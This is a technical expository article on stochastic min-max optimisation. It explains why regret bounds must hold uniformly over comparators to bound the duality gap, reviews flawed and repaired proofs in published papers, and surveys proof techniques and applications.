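Each uniform guarantee implies its pointwise counterpart with the same r. For expectations, R_X(u) is at most the maximum over all comparators, so its expected value is at most the expected maximum. For probabilities, if the bound holds for every u on a given run, it holds for any particular u on that run.

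Converting between expected and high-probability bounds weakens the guarantee. Since the duality gap is never negative, Markov's inequality shows that an expected gap of ε implies a gap of at most ε/δ with probability at least 1 − δ, which is a hundred times weaker for δ = 0.01. In the other direction, the expected gap is at most the high-probability bound plus δ times the largest possible gap, which adds 2δ in the running example. Markov's inequality doesn't apply to a pointwise guarantee, because the regret against a fixed u can be negative on some runs and large on others, and these can cancel in the expectation.

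A pointwise guarantee does not generally imply a uniform one, but a high-probability guarantee does when only a few comparators matter. In the running example, the regret is linear in u, so its maximum over [−1, 1] is at u = −1 or u = 1. If the bound fails with probability at most δ at each endpoint, it holds for every u with probability at least 1 − 2δ. A pointwise guarantee in expectation does not imply a uniform one, even in one dimension.

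### Zero on paper, two in fact

Suppose the average play (x̄, ȳ) in the running example is (1,1) or (−1,−1), each with probability 1/2. For a fixed pair of comparators (u, v), the gap f(x̄, v) − f(u, ȳ) is v − u in the first case and u − v in the second.

| Comparators (u, v) | Gap at (1, 1) | Gap at (−1, −1) | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | −2 | 2 | 0 |
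| best responses | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The expected gap is 0 against every fixed pair, while the true gap is 2 on every run, the largest value possible in this game. This example is a bounded version of one that Alacaoglu, Cevher and Wright (2022) give in *On the Complexity of a Practical Primal-Dual Coordinate Method*. In theirs, play in round k is (k, k) or (−k, −k) with equal probability, so play diverges while the expected gap against every fixed pair remains 0. They call the pointwise criterion the "max of expectation" and the uniform one the "expectation of max".

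The failure occurs because f is linear in each argument, so the expected value of vx̄ − uȳ depends only on the means of x̄ and ȳ over all possible runs. The largest expected gap over fixed pairs is therefore the duality gap of the mean output. In the example the mean output is (0,0), which is the equilibrium but is not the output of any run. Averaging the outputs of many independent runs would approach it, but even with 100 runs the expected gap would be about 0.16. Alacaoglu and colleagues leave one competing result for linearly constrained problems out of their comparison because it concerns the expected output, which a user normally does not have.

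The equilibrium is a comparator fixed in advance, but the gap measured against it alone can be zero at points that are not equilibria. In the running example, this gap is f(x̄, 0) − f(0, ȳ), which equals 0 at every point of the square. The general form, f(x̄, y⋆) − f(x⋆, ȳ), appears in the literature as a Bregman distance to the solution. Alacaoglu, Fercoq and Cevher (2020), in *On the convergence of stochastic primal-dual hybrid gradient*, point out that it can tend to zero without the iterates approaching a solution, unless the functions that generate it are strictly convex.

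Replacing expectations with high probabilities rules out the coin-flip example, because the gap against (−1, 1) is 2 on half the runs. In higher dimensions, a high-probability bound for each fixed comparator is not enough. Let f(x,y) = ⟨x, y⟩, with both players restricted to the unit ball in 100 dimensions, and suppose that x̄ = 0 while ȳ is a unit vector in a uniformly random direction. The gap against a fixed pair (u, v) is then −⟨u, ȳ⟩. For a fixed unit vector u, this is typically about 0.1 in size and exceeds 0.3 on only about one run in a thousand. But the best response u = −ȳ depends on the run, and the gap against it is always 1. A bound of 0.3 therefore holds with probability 99.9 per cent for each fixed comparator, but never for all comparators at once.

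### How far apart the two bounds are

The same effect appears in the total noise S. In dimension 100, noise vectors whose entries are independent random signs times 0.1 have length 1. For a fixed unit vector u, each round adds 1/100 to the variance of ⟨S, u⟩, so after T = 10,000 rounds ⟨S, u⟩ has variance 100 and a typical size of 10. The maximum of ⟨S, u⟩ over all unit vectors u is the length of S. The expected squared length of S is the sum of the squared lengths of the noise vectors, 10,000, so the maximum is about 100.

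The noise term per round is about 0.001 for a fixed comparator and 0.01 for the worst one. Both terms shrink like 1/√T, so their ratio, the square root of the dimension, stays the same as T grows. A pointwise proof therefore gets the constant and its dependence on the dimension wrong here. Getting the worst-case term down to 0.001 takes a million rounds, a hundred times as many as the pointwise calculation gives.

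A loose pointwise bound can hide the difference between a guarantee for one fixed comparator and a guarantee for all of them at once. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the standard tool for sums of bounded martingale differences, uses only the largest possible size of each term. Here no term exceeds 1, and the inequality bounds ⟨S, u⟩ for a fixed u by √(2T ln(1/δ)), which is about 303 for δ = 0.01. This happens to exceed the true maximum of about 100. A proof that wrongly uses the pointwise bound for all comparators can therefore still give a number that holds in practice, which may be part of why such steps are easy to miss.

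### Two published proofs

The primal-dual hybrid gradient method is widely used for convex-concave games in which the two players interact only through a bilinear term. In a stochastic version by Chambolle and co-authors, the minimiser updates its whole vector in each round but the maximiser updates only one randomly chosen block of coordinates, so the noise comes from the choice of block. Chambolle and co-authors stated that the expected duality gap of average play shrinks like 1/T.

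Alacaoglu and colleagues found in 2020 that the end of that proof has the supremum and the expectation in the wrong order. Bounding the expected gap for each fixed pair and then taking the supremum over pairs bounds the supremum of the expected gap, which is at most the expected supremum and may be much smaller. They could not find a simple repair with existing techniques, so they wrote a new proof. The old proof takes a conditional expectation in every round, which removes the noise terms early but is valid only for comparators that do not depend on the noise. The new proof keeps the noise terms until the end, using an auxiliary sequence to control them, and takes the supremum on each run before taking the expectation, with the same 1/T rate.

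Readers had already disagreed about what the original theorem established. *A Doubly-Randomized Block-Coordinate Primal-Dual Method for Large-scale Saddle Point Problems* (Jalilzadeh, Yazdandoost Hamedani and colleagues, 2019) includes a table that sorts earlier guarantees by the quantity they bound. It lists the result of Chambolle and co-authors as a bound on the expected gap for each fixed pair, which is the reading the original proof supports.

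The high-probability version of the problem occurs in the February 2020 preprint by Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2020), *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, which analyses learners that estimate their gradients by sampling. Its Proposition 1 fixes a comparator u and applies the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality. With probability at least 1 − p,

R(u) ≤ R̃(u) + (M + M̃)√(2T log(1/p)),

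where R̃(u) is the regret computed from the estimated gradients, and M and M̃ bound how much the true and the estimated loss can vary over the decision set. This is a correct pointwise guarantee.

Farina and colleagues then apply it to both players. For each pair of comparators, they bound the gap of average play against that pair with probability at least 1 − 2p. Since the inequality holds for all pairs, they conclude in Proposition 2 that the duality gap satisfies the same bound with probability at least 1 − 2p. But the inequality can fail on different runs for different pairs. Each pair's set of bad runs has probability at most 2p, but the union of these sets may have a much larger probability and may even include every run. The duality gap uses the best responses on the run that occurred, and the inequality may fail on that run for those comparators.

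The conclusion that the gap tends to zero still holds with a larger constant. The difference R(u) − R̃(u) is linear in u apart from a constant, so it is largest at a corner of the decision set, which in these games is a pure strategy, meaning a fixed action at every decision point. If a player has N pure strategies, one can apply Proposition 1 to each with failure probability p/N. The bound then holds for all comparators at once with probability at least 1 − p, and log(1/p) becomes log(N/p). With 100 decision points and two actions at each, N is at most 2¹⁰⁰. For p = 0.01, the logarithm rises from 4.6 to at most 73.9, so the noise term becomes up to four times as large, and offsetting it takes up to sixteen times as many rounds. The original formula may still be true in many games, because Azuma–Hoeffding is so loose, but the preprint's argument does not prove it.

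### When a pointwise guarantee is enough

Ordinary minimisation of a convex function F needs only one comparator, the minimiser x⋆, because F(x̄) − F(x⋆) is at most R(x⋆)/T. Since x⋆ depends on F and not on the noise, it is fixed before the run, though unknown. A pointwise regret bound at x⋆, either in expectation or with high probability, is therefore sufficient.

The same is true of a learner whose opponent does not react to it. If the opponent's moves are independent of the learner's noise, the best fixed choice against those moves is also independent of that noise.

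Many games come from minimising a worst case, F(x) = max over v of f(x,v), and there only the minimiser's output matters. Half a uniform guarantee will do. At an equilibrium, F(x⋆) = f(x⋆, y⋆) ≥ f(x⋆, ȳ), and therefore

F(x̄) − F(x⋆) ≤ [R_X(x⋆) + max over v of R_Y(v)] / T.

The minimiser's regret bound only needs to hold at x⋆, but the maximiser's must hold for every v at once, because the worst v for x̄ depends on x̄, which itself depends on the noise.

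Games with enough curvature form another exception. Suppose f is strongly convex in x with constant μ and strongly concave in y with constant ν, so that it curves away from its tangents at least as fast as (μ/2) or (ν/2) times the squared distance. The equilibrium is then unique. Mehta, Diakonikolas and Harchaoui (2026), in *Efficient Methods for Min-Max Optimization with Dual-Linear Coupling*, use it as the comparator pair in this case, and the inequalities with which they define it add up to

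f(x, y⋆) − f(x⋆, y) ≥ (μ/2)‖x − x⋆‖² + (ν/2)‖y − y⋆‖².

The gap against this one fixed pair can now be small only if play is close to equilibrium. For example, adding x²/2 − y²/2 to the running example changes the gap against (0,0) from 0 to (x² + y²)/2. The true duality gap is x² + y², twice as large.

In other cases, the conversion weakens the guarantee more. If f changes by at most G per unit of distance in either variable, the duality gap is at most G(‖x − x⋆‖ + ‖y − y⋆‖). For μ = ν, an expected gap of ε against the equilibrium then guarantees only that the expected duality gap is at most 2G√(ε/μ). With G = μ = 1, guaranteeing an expected duality gap of at most 0.02 this way requires ε = 0.0001. Several of the strongly convex results in the table by Jalilzadeh and colleagues avoid the conversion by bounding the expected squared distance to the equilibrium directly.

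### What recent papers choose

Without strong curvature, authors still differ over which criterion to bound. Mehta and colleagues state their main theorems for a fixed pair (u, v), bound the expected gap, and then take the supremum over compact sets. Tracking a fixed pair, which they describe as standard for primal-dual methods of this type, lets them analyze problems with and without strong convexity together. They call a supremum taken before the expectation an "even stronger" criterion and discuss separately how to adapt the proofs to it because, they say, many of the technical ideas stay the same. Getting a bound on the duality gap from this work therefore requires the adapted version, not just the main theorems.

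The stronger criterion can take more computation to guarantee. Alacaoglu and colleagues (2022) study a method that updates randomly chosen coordinates, for games with a bilinear term ⟨Ax, y⟩. When the matrix A is sparse, their bound on the computation needed for accuracy ε is proportional to the largest Euclidean norm of any row of A under the pointwise criterion, and to the spectral norm of A under the uniform one. The spectral norm is at least as large as the largest row norm and can be √n times as large for a matrix with n rows. They leave open whether a better proof could close this gap. Until someone settles the question, comparing one method's pointwise bound with another's uniform bound can make the first method look faster only because its guarantee is weaker.

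Xiao and Liu (2026), in *On the Convergence of Doubly Stochastic Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient Method*, prove a bound that covers all comparators at once for a method in which both players update random blocks. The players' sets may be unbounded, so the bound takes the maximum over a bounded region B, which gives a restricted duality gap. Xiao and Liu first derive an inequality in expectation for each fixed pair of comparators. They then return to the individual run and bound the noise over all of B before averaging over runs. The expected restricted gap still shrinks like 1/T. Covering every comparator adds two terms to the bound: a second copy of the largest squared distance term, measured from the starting point to points in B, and a constant for the accumulated noise.

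## Proving a bound that covers every comparator

A noisy learner's linearised regret against u is its regret on the gradients it received plus the noise term

W(u) = Σ ⟨εₜ, u − xₜ⟩ = ⟨S, u⟩ − Σ ⟨εₜ, xₜ⟩, where S = Σ εₜ.

Mirror descent already bounds the first part for every u on every run, by V(x₁, u)/η + (η/2) Σ ‖gₜ + εₜ‖∗². The sum does not involve u, though noise makes it larger. In Euclidean geometry, for example, the expected squared length of a noisy gradient is ‖gₜ‖² + E‖εₜ‖², since the cross term averages to zero.

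The last step is to bound the largest value of W(u) over the decision set. We can do this by checking the corners of the set, measuring the length of S, or running an imaginary learner on the noise. These methods can give bounds that differ by a factor of more than a hundred on the same problem. The comparisons below assume bounded noise.

### Counting corners

On a set with flat sides, W(u) is largest at a corner, so a union bound works, as in the repair of the argument by Farina and colleagues: each of the N corners gets a failure probability of δ/N. If no term of W(u) exceeds b in size, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

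W(u) ≤ b√(2T ln(N/δ)) for every u.

A simplex with 1,000 actions has 1,000 corners. If every entry of the noise is at most σ in size, then b = 2σ, because the absolute values of the entries of u − xₜ sum to at most 2. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 6.1σ√T for one corner and 9.6σ√T for all of them. To reach the same bound per round, covering every comparator therefore takes only 2.5 times as many rounds as covering one corner.

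The expected maximum obeys a similar bound. For any λ > 0, exp(λ max Sᵢ) is at most Σ exp(λSᵢ), and a random number ε with mean zero and values in [−σ, σ] satisfies E exp(λε) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2). Applying this round by round and taking logarithms gives E max Sᵢ ≤ (ln n)/λ + λσ²T/2. Minimizing the right-hand side over λ gives σ√(2T ln n). Since Σ ⟨εₜ, xₜ⟩ has expectation zero, this also bounds the expected maximum of W. For 1,000 actions, the bound is about 3.7σ√T.

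A ball has no corners to count, but a finite net can stand in for them. Put as many points as possible into the unit ball of dimension d while keeping every two of them more than 1/2 apart. Balls of radius 1/4 around these points do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius 5/4, so there are at most 5ᵈ points. Every other point of the unit ball lies within 1/2 of one of them, or there would have been room for another. If u is the unit vector in the direction of S and p is the nearest net point, then

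‖S‖ = ⟨S, u⟩ ≤ ⟨S, p⟩ + ‖S‖/2,

so ‖S‖ is at most twice the largest ⟨S, p⟩ over the net. The logarithm ln(N/δ) becomes d ln 5 + ln(1/δ), and the bound grows like √d. For d = 1,000 and noise vectors of length at most σ, the bound on the expected maximum is 113σ√T.

Most of this comes from the crude assumption that the noise could have its full length along every net direction at once. If the noise entries are independent random signs times σ/√d, the noise along any fixed direction is typically √d times smaller than σ, and the same net gives 3.6σ√T in every dimension. A net gives a good bound if the proof uses the noise level in each direction rather than only the length of the noise vector.

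A similar dimension term occurs in ordinary stochastic minimisation. Nemirovski and colleagues compare noisy mirror descent with a method that draws one large sample and minimises the average loss over it. The standard estimate of the sample size for the second method contains n ln(RM/ε) as well as ln(1/δ), where n is the dimension, R the radius of the set, M a bound on the gradients and ε the accuracy. Their estimate for mirror descent has no such term. The minimiser of a sample average depends on the whole sample, so the proof has to control the average at every candidate point, whereas the proof for mirror descent has to handle only the comparator x⋆.

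### Measuring the total noise

On a ball of radius r around the origin, the largest value of ⟨S, u⟩ is r‖S‖. Since E‖S‖² = Σ E‖εₜ‖² ≤ σ²T, the expected maximum of W is at most rσ√T in any dimension.

A high-probability version needs a vector concentration inequality, which bounds the length of a random sum directly instead of one coordinate at a time. For noise vectors of length at most σ, a short proof uses cosh(a) = (eᵃ + e⁻ᵃ)/2. Let s be the total noise before a round and ε the noise in that round.

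1. The squared length of the new total, ‖s + ε‖², is at most ‖s‖² + σ² + 2⟨s, ε⟩, and ⟨s, ε⟩ lies between −σ‖s‖ and σ‖s‖.
2. The function cosh(λ√a) is increasing and convex in a, because its power series has only positive coefficients. Between the two extreme values of ⟨s, ε⟩ it therefore lies below its chord.
3. Since ⟨s, ε⟩ averages to zero, the midpoint of its range, E cosh(λ‖s + ε‖) is at most the average of the two endpoint values, cosh(λ(‖s‖ + σ)) and cosh(λ(‖s‖ − σ)). That average equals cosh(λ‖s‖) cosh(λσ).
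4. Since cosh(λσ) ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2), T rounds give E cosh(λ‖S‖) ≤ exp(λ²σ²T/2). Markov's inequality with λ = ℓ/(σ²T) then yields P(‖S‖ ≥ ℓ) ≤ 2 exp(−ℓ²/(2σ²T)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the length of S is therefore at most σ√(2T ln(2/δ)). Papers usually cite this result as Pinelis's inequality. For δ = 0.01 the bound is 3.3σ√T, compared with 3.0σ√T for a single fixed direction. Covering all directions at once only changes ln(1/δ) to ln(2/δ). The remaining part of W, Σ ⟨εₜ, xₜ⟩, is a single sum of martingale differences, which Azuma–Hoeffding bounds using a separate part of the failure probability δ.

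The bound from this argument depends on the shape of the comparator set. On the simplex, a noise vector with 1,000 entries of size σ has Euclidean length σ√1,000, so the bound on the expected maximum is 31.6σ√T, more than eight times the bound from counting corners. The norm that matches the simplex is the largest entry of S, and bounding that entry gives the factor √(ln n) again.

### An imaginary learner for the noise

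The third argument can use whichever geometry suits the set. It is easiest to see in the running example, with a fair coin εₜ = ±1 as the minimiser's noise. A gambler who could choose one constant stake u in [−1, 1] after all the tosses would win uS = |S|. Compare a second gambler who has no such foresight and updates the stake by

qₜ₊₁ = project(qₜ + λεₜ), with q₁ = 0.

The second gambler is running projected gradient descent with losses −εₜq. By the usual regret bound, the constant stake wins at most 1/(2λ) + λT/2 more than they do, which is √T when λ = 1/√T. The second gambler sets each stake before the toss, so their expected winnings are zero and E|S| ≤ √T. The algorithm is used only in the proof, where its regret bound gives a bound on the expected maximum of a random sum.

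Neu and Okolo (2024), in *Dealing with unbounded gradients in stochastic saddle-point optimization*, call this the "ghost-iterate" trick. They regard it as an application of Rakhlin and Sridharan's more general technique, which uses online learning to bound the largest of many martingales. The version for games comes from Nemirovski and colleagues, who treat both players as one learner.

Let ω_x and ω_y be the players' mirror-descent functions, and let Θ_x be the largest value of ω_x on X minus its smallest, with Θ_y defined likewise. Let M_x² and M_y² bound the expected squared dual norms of the noisy gradients. Write zₜ = (xₜ, yₜ) for the joint play, c = (u, v) for a pair of comparators and Fₜ = (gₜ, −hₜ) for the joint gradient, where the minus sign turns the maximiser into a minimiser. The players receive F̂ₜ = Fₜ + Δₜ. The joint function

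ω(z) = ω_x(x)/(2Θ_x) + ω_y(y)/(2Θ_y)

varies by at most 1 over the joint decision set. If play starts at its minimiser z₁, then V(z₁, c) ≤ 1 for every c. In the norm that belongs to ω, the expected squared dual norm of F̂ₜ is at most

M² = 2Θ_x M_x² + 2Θ_y M_y².

Joint mirror descent with step size η is the same as the two players running mirror descent separately with step sizes 2Θ_xη and 2Θ_yη, so the joint notation does not change how they play.

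The proof has six steps.

1. The step inequality for mirror descent, summed over the rounds, gives η Σ ⟨F̂ₜ, zₜ − c⟩ ≤ 1 + (η²/2) Σ ‖F̂ₜ‖∗² for every c.

2. Replacing the noisy gradients by the true ones adds the noise term: Σ ⟨Fₜ, zₜ − c⟩ = Σ ⟨F̂ₜ, zₜ − c⟩ + Σ ⟨Δₜ, c − zₜ⟩.

3. Define an auxiliary sequence by q₁ = z₁ and let qₜ₊₁ minimise −η⟨Δₜ, q⟩ + V(qₜ, q). This is mirror descent on the vectors −Δₜ, so the same step inequality gives η Σ ⟨Δₜ, c − qₜ⟩ ≤ 1 + (η²/2) Σ ‖Δₜ‖∗² for every c, on every run.

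4. Add and subtract qₜ in the noise term: ⟨Δₜ, c − zₜ⟩ = ⟨Δₜ, c − qₜ⟩ + ⟨Δₜ, qₜ − zₜ⟩. Step 3 bounds the sum of the first parts for all c at once. The second part does not contain c, and both qₜ and zₜ depend only on noise from earlier rounds, so it is a martingale difference.

5. Take the maximum over c first and the expectation afterwards. The martingale differences vanish, which leaves

η E[max over c of Σ ⟨Fₜ, zₜ − c⟩] ≤ 2 + (η²/2) Σ E‖F̂ₜ‖∗² + (η²/2) Σ E‖Δₜ‖∗².

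6. The first expected squared norm is at most M². The true gradient is the conditional mean of the noisy one, so its norm is at most M as well, and ‖Δₜ‖∗² ≤ 2‖F̂ₜ‖∗² + 2‖Fₜ‖∗² has expectation at most 4M². The right-hand side of step 5 is therefore at most 2 + (5/2)η²M²T.

The sum in step 5 is at least R_X(u) + R_Y(v). Dividing by ηT and applying the regret-to-gap inequality gives

E[gap(x̄, ȳ)] ≤ 2/(ηT) + (5/2)ηM².

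The step size η = 2/(M√(5T)) makes the two terms equal, so the expected duality gap of average play is at most 2√5·M/√T. The paper omits the expectation sign from its general constant-step bound, but the derivation bounds only the expected gap, not the gap on every run. If the step size ηₜ varies over time and the average weights each round by ηₜ, the same proof bounds the expected gap by [2 + (5/2)M² Σ ηₜ²]/Σ ηₜ.

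### What the extra coverage costs

Steps 1 and 2 are enough to prove a bound of √2·M/√T for one pair of comparators fixed in advance. The bound that covers every pair is √10 times larger, so the same guarantee requires ten times as many rounds.

Much of that factor is slack. The auxiliary sequence exists only on paper, so its step size need not equal the players' step size. Suppose that E‖Δₜ‖∗² is at most σ². With a separate step size λ in step 3, the noise contributes 1/λ + λσ²T/2, whose minimum is σ√(2T). Choosing the players' step size as √2/(M√T) then gives

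E[gap(x̄, ȳ)] ≤ √2·(M + σ)/√T.

Making the bound hold for every comparator now adds a term proportional to the noise, so the term is zero when there is no noise. Even in the worst case, σ = 2M, this bound is slightly lower than 2√5·M/√T.

In the running example, suppose each player's gradient has an error of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and play starts at (0,0), the minimiser of ω. This point is also the equilibrium, but the bound does not use that fact. The functions x²/2 and y²/2 give Θ_x = Θ_y = 1/2. Each noisy gradient has an expected square of at most 2, so M = 2, and σ = √2. The original bound is 8.9/√T, which guarantees an expected gap of at most 0.1 after 8,000 rounds. The version with two step sizes has a bound of 4.8/√T and needs about 2,330 rounds for the same guarantee.

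The auxiliary learner can also use a different geometry or algorithm from the real learner, because only the first part of the proof depends on how the players choose their moves. For instance, if a player uses regret matching on a simplex, the analysis can combine regret matching's bound on the noisy gradients with an entropy-based auxiliary sequence for the noise.

The argument above gives an error of order 1/√T, but Alacaoglu and colleagues needed order 1/T when they repaired the proof for the stochastic primal-dual hybrid gradient method in 2020. The noise in that method comes from updating one random block of the maximiser's vector instead of all of it, so it is small when the blocks barely move. The expected sum of the blocks' squared movements is bounded independently of T. The auxiliary sequence therefore adds a constant to the total regret instead of a multiple of √T, and dividing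 by T keeps the error at order 1/T.

### Why one source of noise can serve both players

The proof uses the facts that Δₜ has conditional mean zero and that its expected squared norm is a weighted sum of the expected squared norms of the two players' parts. Both hold however strongly the players' errors are correlated, so the proof does not need to assume independence.

Nemirovski and colleagues therefore let a single random draw produce both gradients. When the task is to minimise the largest of m expected losses, one data point gives the maximiser m observed losses and the minimiser a gradient, so an unusual data point disturbs both at once. In the running example, both players could share one coin. Their total noises would then be the same number S, and the expected sum of the two maxima would be 2E|S| ≤ 2√T, the same bound as for two separate coins.

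When the noise is sampled matters more than whether the two players' noise is correlated. Suppose the true payoff is xy, but the players see (1 + c)xy, where c = ±1 is a fair coin flip. If the minimiser updates first, it moves to xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(1 + c)yₜ. If the maximiser then computes its gradient at xₜ₊₁ with the same coin flip, the gradient's error is c·xₜ₊₁. This error has mean −ηyₜ rather than zero, because xₜ₊₁ already depends on c. A program that alternates the updates should therefore draw a fresh sample for the second player.

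### A simplex and a ball

The table gives the bounds on the expected maximum of W(u) as multiples of σ√T. The constant σ bounds each entry of the noise vector for the simplex and the vector's length for the unit ball.

| Argument | Simplex with 1,000 actions | Unit ball of dimension 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| corners or a net | 3.7 | 113 |
| Euclidean length of S | 31.6 | 1 |
| auxiliary sequence | 3.7, with entropy | 1, with Euclidean distance |

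On the simplex, the entropy-based auxiliary learner has regret at most (ln n)/λ + λσ²T/2, the same bound that came from the exponentials of the corner sums. On the ball, the Euclidean learner has regret at most r²/(2λ) + λσ²T/2. Minimizing this over λ gives rσ√T, which equals the direct bound on r E‖S‖. In each case, the auxiliary sequence matches the better of the other two bounds.

The play is the same whichever proof is used, but the number of rounds the bounds require differs greatly. To reduce the noise term per round to 0.01σ on the simplex, they require 138,000 rounds with the entropy-based sequence and ten million with the Euclidean length. On the ball, they require 10,000 rounds with the Euclidean length and 129 million with the crude net.

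A better proof could not remove the σ/√T term on the ball. Juditsky, Nemirovski and Tauvel (2011), in *Solving variational inequalities with Stochastic Mirror-Prox algorithm*, cite a lower bound for variational inequalities, a wider class of problems that includes convex-concave games. On a Euclidean ball of sufficiently high dimension, every algorithm has an expected error at least of order σ/√T after T steps on some problem.

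On a simplex with few corners, the union bound can extend a published high-probability theorem for fixed comparators to every comparator without changing the proof, whereas the other two methods need access to the noise term itself. The union bound also scales well there, because ln n and ln(1/δ) add instead of multiplying. They also add with the auxiliary sequence. For matrix games in which the players sample their gradients, Nemirovski and colleagues guarantee a gap of ρ times the largest matrix entry after a number of rounds proportional to (ln n + ln(1/δ))/ρ².

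### A use from 2025: distances between Markov chains

A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. In *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams*, Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2025) estimate how different two such chains are using only samples of their transitions. A coupling runs the two chains side by side so that each keeps its own probability distribution and neither depends on the other's future. Every pair of states has a cost between 0 and 1, and the distance is the smallest expected total cost over all couplings, with a discount factor γ below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps.

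Calo and colleagues write this minimum as a game. The minimiser chooses a joint distribution over transitions of both chains, along with some conditional distributions. The maximiser chooses a Lagrange multiplier for each equation that a valid coupling must satisfy, to penalise violations. Each round uses one sampled transition from each chain. The minimiser uses multiplicative weights, and the maximiser uses projected gradient ascent.

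The maximiser's half of the guarantee must be uniform over comparators because its comparator, the best response to the minimiser's average play, depends on the entire run. For every violated equation, this best response sets the multiplier to its largest allowed size, with the sign that penalises the violation. The minimiser's half need not be uniform, since its comparator is the optimal coupling, which depends on the chains and not on the samples.

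Average play usually violates the equations slightly, so its cost could be lower than that of any valid coupling. Calo and colleagues round it to a valid coupling and bound the change by a multiple of the total violation. They let the multipliers range up to 6/(1 − γ) for one group of equations and 2/(1 − γ) for another. These limits make the penalty twice the bound on the rounding error, so the gap against the chosen comparators bounds the error in the estimated distance.

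For chains with n₁ and n₂ states, that error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

[√(n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂)) + √((n₁ + n₂) ln(1/δ))] / ((1 − γ)√T).

The number under the first root, m = n₁n₂(n₁ + n₂), is also the number of multipliers with noisy gradients. The multipliers' decision set is a box whose corners lie 6√m/(1 − γ) from the centre, and the length of each round's noise vector is below a fixed constant. The Euclidean bound rσ√T, divided by T, therefore has the same order as the first term. Counting the 2ᵐ corners gives the same order, because ln 2ᵐ is proportional to m and each noise vector has a bounded sum of absolute entries. If both chains have ten states and δ = 0.01, the first term in the bracket is 45 and the second is 10, ignoring the constants hidden by the order notation, so high confidence accounts for a small part of the bound.

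In one experiment, Calo and colleagues used the estimated distances to choose among models of an unknown random walk. The distance was smallest for the model with the correct parameter.

### Unbounded decision sets

All three arguments use the size of the decision set. If x and y can be any real numbers, the gap of f(x,y) = xy is infinite everywhere except at (0,0), because even when x̄ is a tiny positive number, the maximiser can make x̄v arbitrarily large by choosing a large enough v. Noise has the same effect on regret, since ⟨S, u⟩ has no upper limit unless S happens to be zero, and so no single number can bound the regret against every u.

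One remedy is to restrict the comparators but not the players. For a bounded set B of pairs, the restricted gap is the maximum of f(x̄, v) − f(u, ȳ) over (u, v) in B. On the square [−r, r] × [−r, r], the restricted gap of xy is r(|x̄| + |ȳ|). The theorem of Alacaoglu and colleagues holds for any such B, with a constant that grows with the squared distance from the starting point to the farthest point of B. Their algorithm does not use B, so a reader can choose B to suit the application.

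The choice of B still needs care. If average play lies in the interior of B and its restricted gap is zero, it is an equilibrium, because a local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. If average play lies outside B, the restricted gap may be uninformative. For example, if average play in the game xy is (1, 1) and B restricts u to [1, 2] and v to [−2, −1], the restricted gap is −1 − 1 = −2, while the true gap is infinite.

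Another remedy is a bound that grows with the comparator. Alacaoglu and colleagues use a smoothed gap, which subtracts a penalty for distant comparators before taking the supremum. With one parameter β for both players and penalties centred on the starting point, it is

sup over (u, v) of [f(x̄, v) − f(u, ȳ) − (β/2)(‖u − x₁‖² + ‖v − y₁‖²)].

For the game xy and a start at (0,0), the smoothed gap equals (x̄² + ȳ²)/(2β), which is finite. Moving the penalty to the other side of the inequality turns any bound on the smoothed gap into a bound for every comparator on the same run. The new bound has an extra term that grows with the comparator's squared distance from the start.

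The expected smoothed gap can be shown to be of order 1/T for parameters that also shrink like 1/T, without requiring a bounded set. If β = 1/T and the expected smoothed gap is at most C/T, then in the example the expected value of x̄² + ȳ² is at most 2C/T². Average play therefore approaches the equilibrium, even though its ordinary gap may be infinite throughout. In problems with linear constraints, where the maximiser's choices are Lagrange multipliers of unknown size, the same reasoning bounds the constraint violation and the error in the objective.

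### When the gradients can grow as well

On an unbounded set, the constant M may not exist either. The minimiser's gradient in xy is y, so large moves by one player mean large gradients for the other. With exact gradients and no projection, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²). Over 1,000 rounds, the distance grows by a factor of 145 with η = 0.1, but only 1.65 with η = 1/√1,000, so small steps limit the growth in this example. Noise can add to the growth, especially when it is proportional to the players' moves, as it is when they estimate the matrix of a bilinear game from samples.

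Neu and Okolo add a pull towards the starting point. The minimiser's update becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (xₜ − η g̃ₜ + ρη x₁)/(1 + ρη),

where g̃ₜ is the noisy gradient and ρ sets the strength of the pull. The maximiser's update has the same form. For a bilinear game, let L be a number such that multiplying a vector by the sampled matrix increases its root-mean-square length by at most a factor of L. With equal step sizes, the proof sets ρ = 4ηL².

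Setting ρ = 4ηL² makes two terms in the bound on the gap cancel. The maximiser's regret bound contains its squared gradients, which can grow like 2ηL²‖xₜ − x₁‖², and the penalty that pulls the minimiser back contributes −(ρ/2)‖xₜ − x₁‖². The minimiser's squared gradients and the maximiser's penalty cancel in the same way. Only the gradients at the starting point remain, and those are finite however far the players move. The proof does not show that the players' moves stay bounded, and Neu and Okolo think this cannot be shown in general with noisy gradients.

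An auxiliary sequence then allows comparators that depend on the run. With η = 1/(L√(2T)), the expected gap against any such pair (u, v) is at most

2√2·L·E[‖u − x₁‖² + ‖v − y₁‖²]/√T + √2·G₁²/(L√T),

where G₁² is the expected squared length of the two players' noisy gradients at the starting point, added together. In a game with L = 1 and T = 10,000, the pull moves each player only 0.02 per cent of the way back to the start per round.

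The bound's weakness is that its first term grows with the square of the comparator's distance. A comparator ten times as far away makes that term a hundred times as large, and bringing it back to the same level takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Neu and Okolo leave open whether linear growth is possible. They report that Liu and Orabona (2022) achieved it up to logarithmic factors, but assuming that all gradients stay bounded. Jacobsen and Cutkosky (2023), who had found nearly the same regularisation for exact gradients, constructed an online learning problem in which quadratic growth is unavoidable. It is not known whether that example carries over to these games.

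Neu and Okolo apply the method to planning in a Markov decision process, where an agent chooses actions as the state changes, aiming for a high long-run average reward. The maximiser chooses a distribution over state-action pairs, and the minimiser assigns a value to every state. The shortfall of the final policy equals the gap against a comparator pair that includes that policy's value function. This comparator depends on the entire run, and its size is unknown beforehand. If the value function's largest entry is at most B, the expected shortfall is of order B²√(SA ln(SA)/T) after T rounds, for S states and A actions. The algorithm does not require B as an input, but doubling B multiplies the number of rounds needed to guarantee the same expected shortfall by sixteen.

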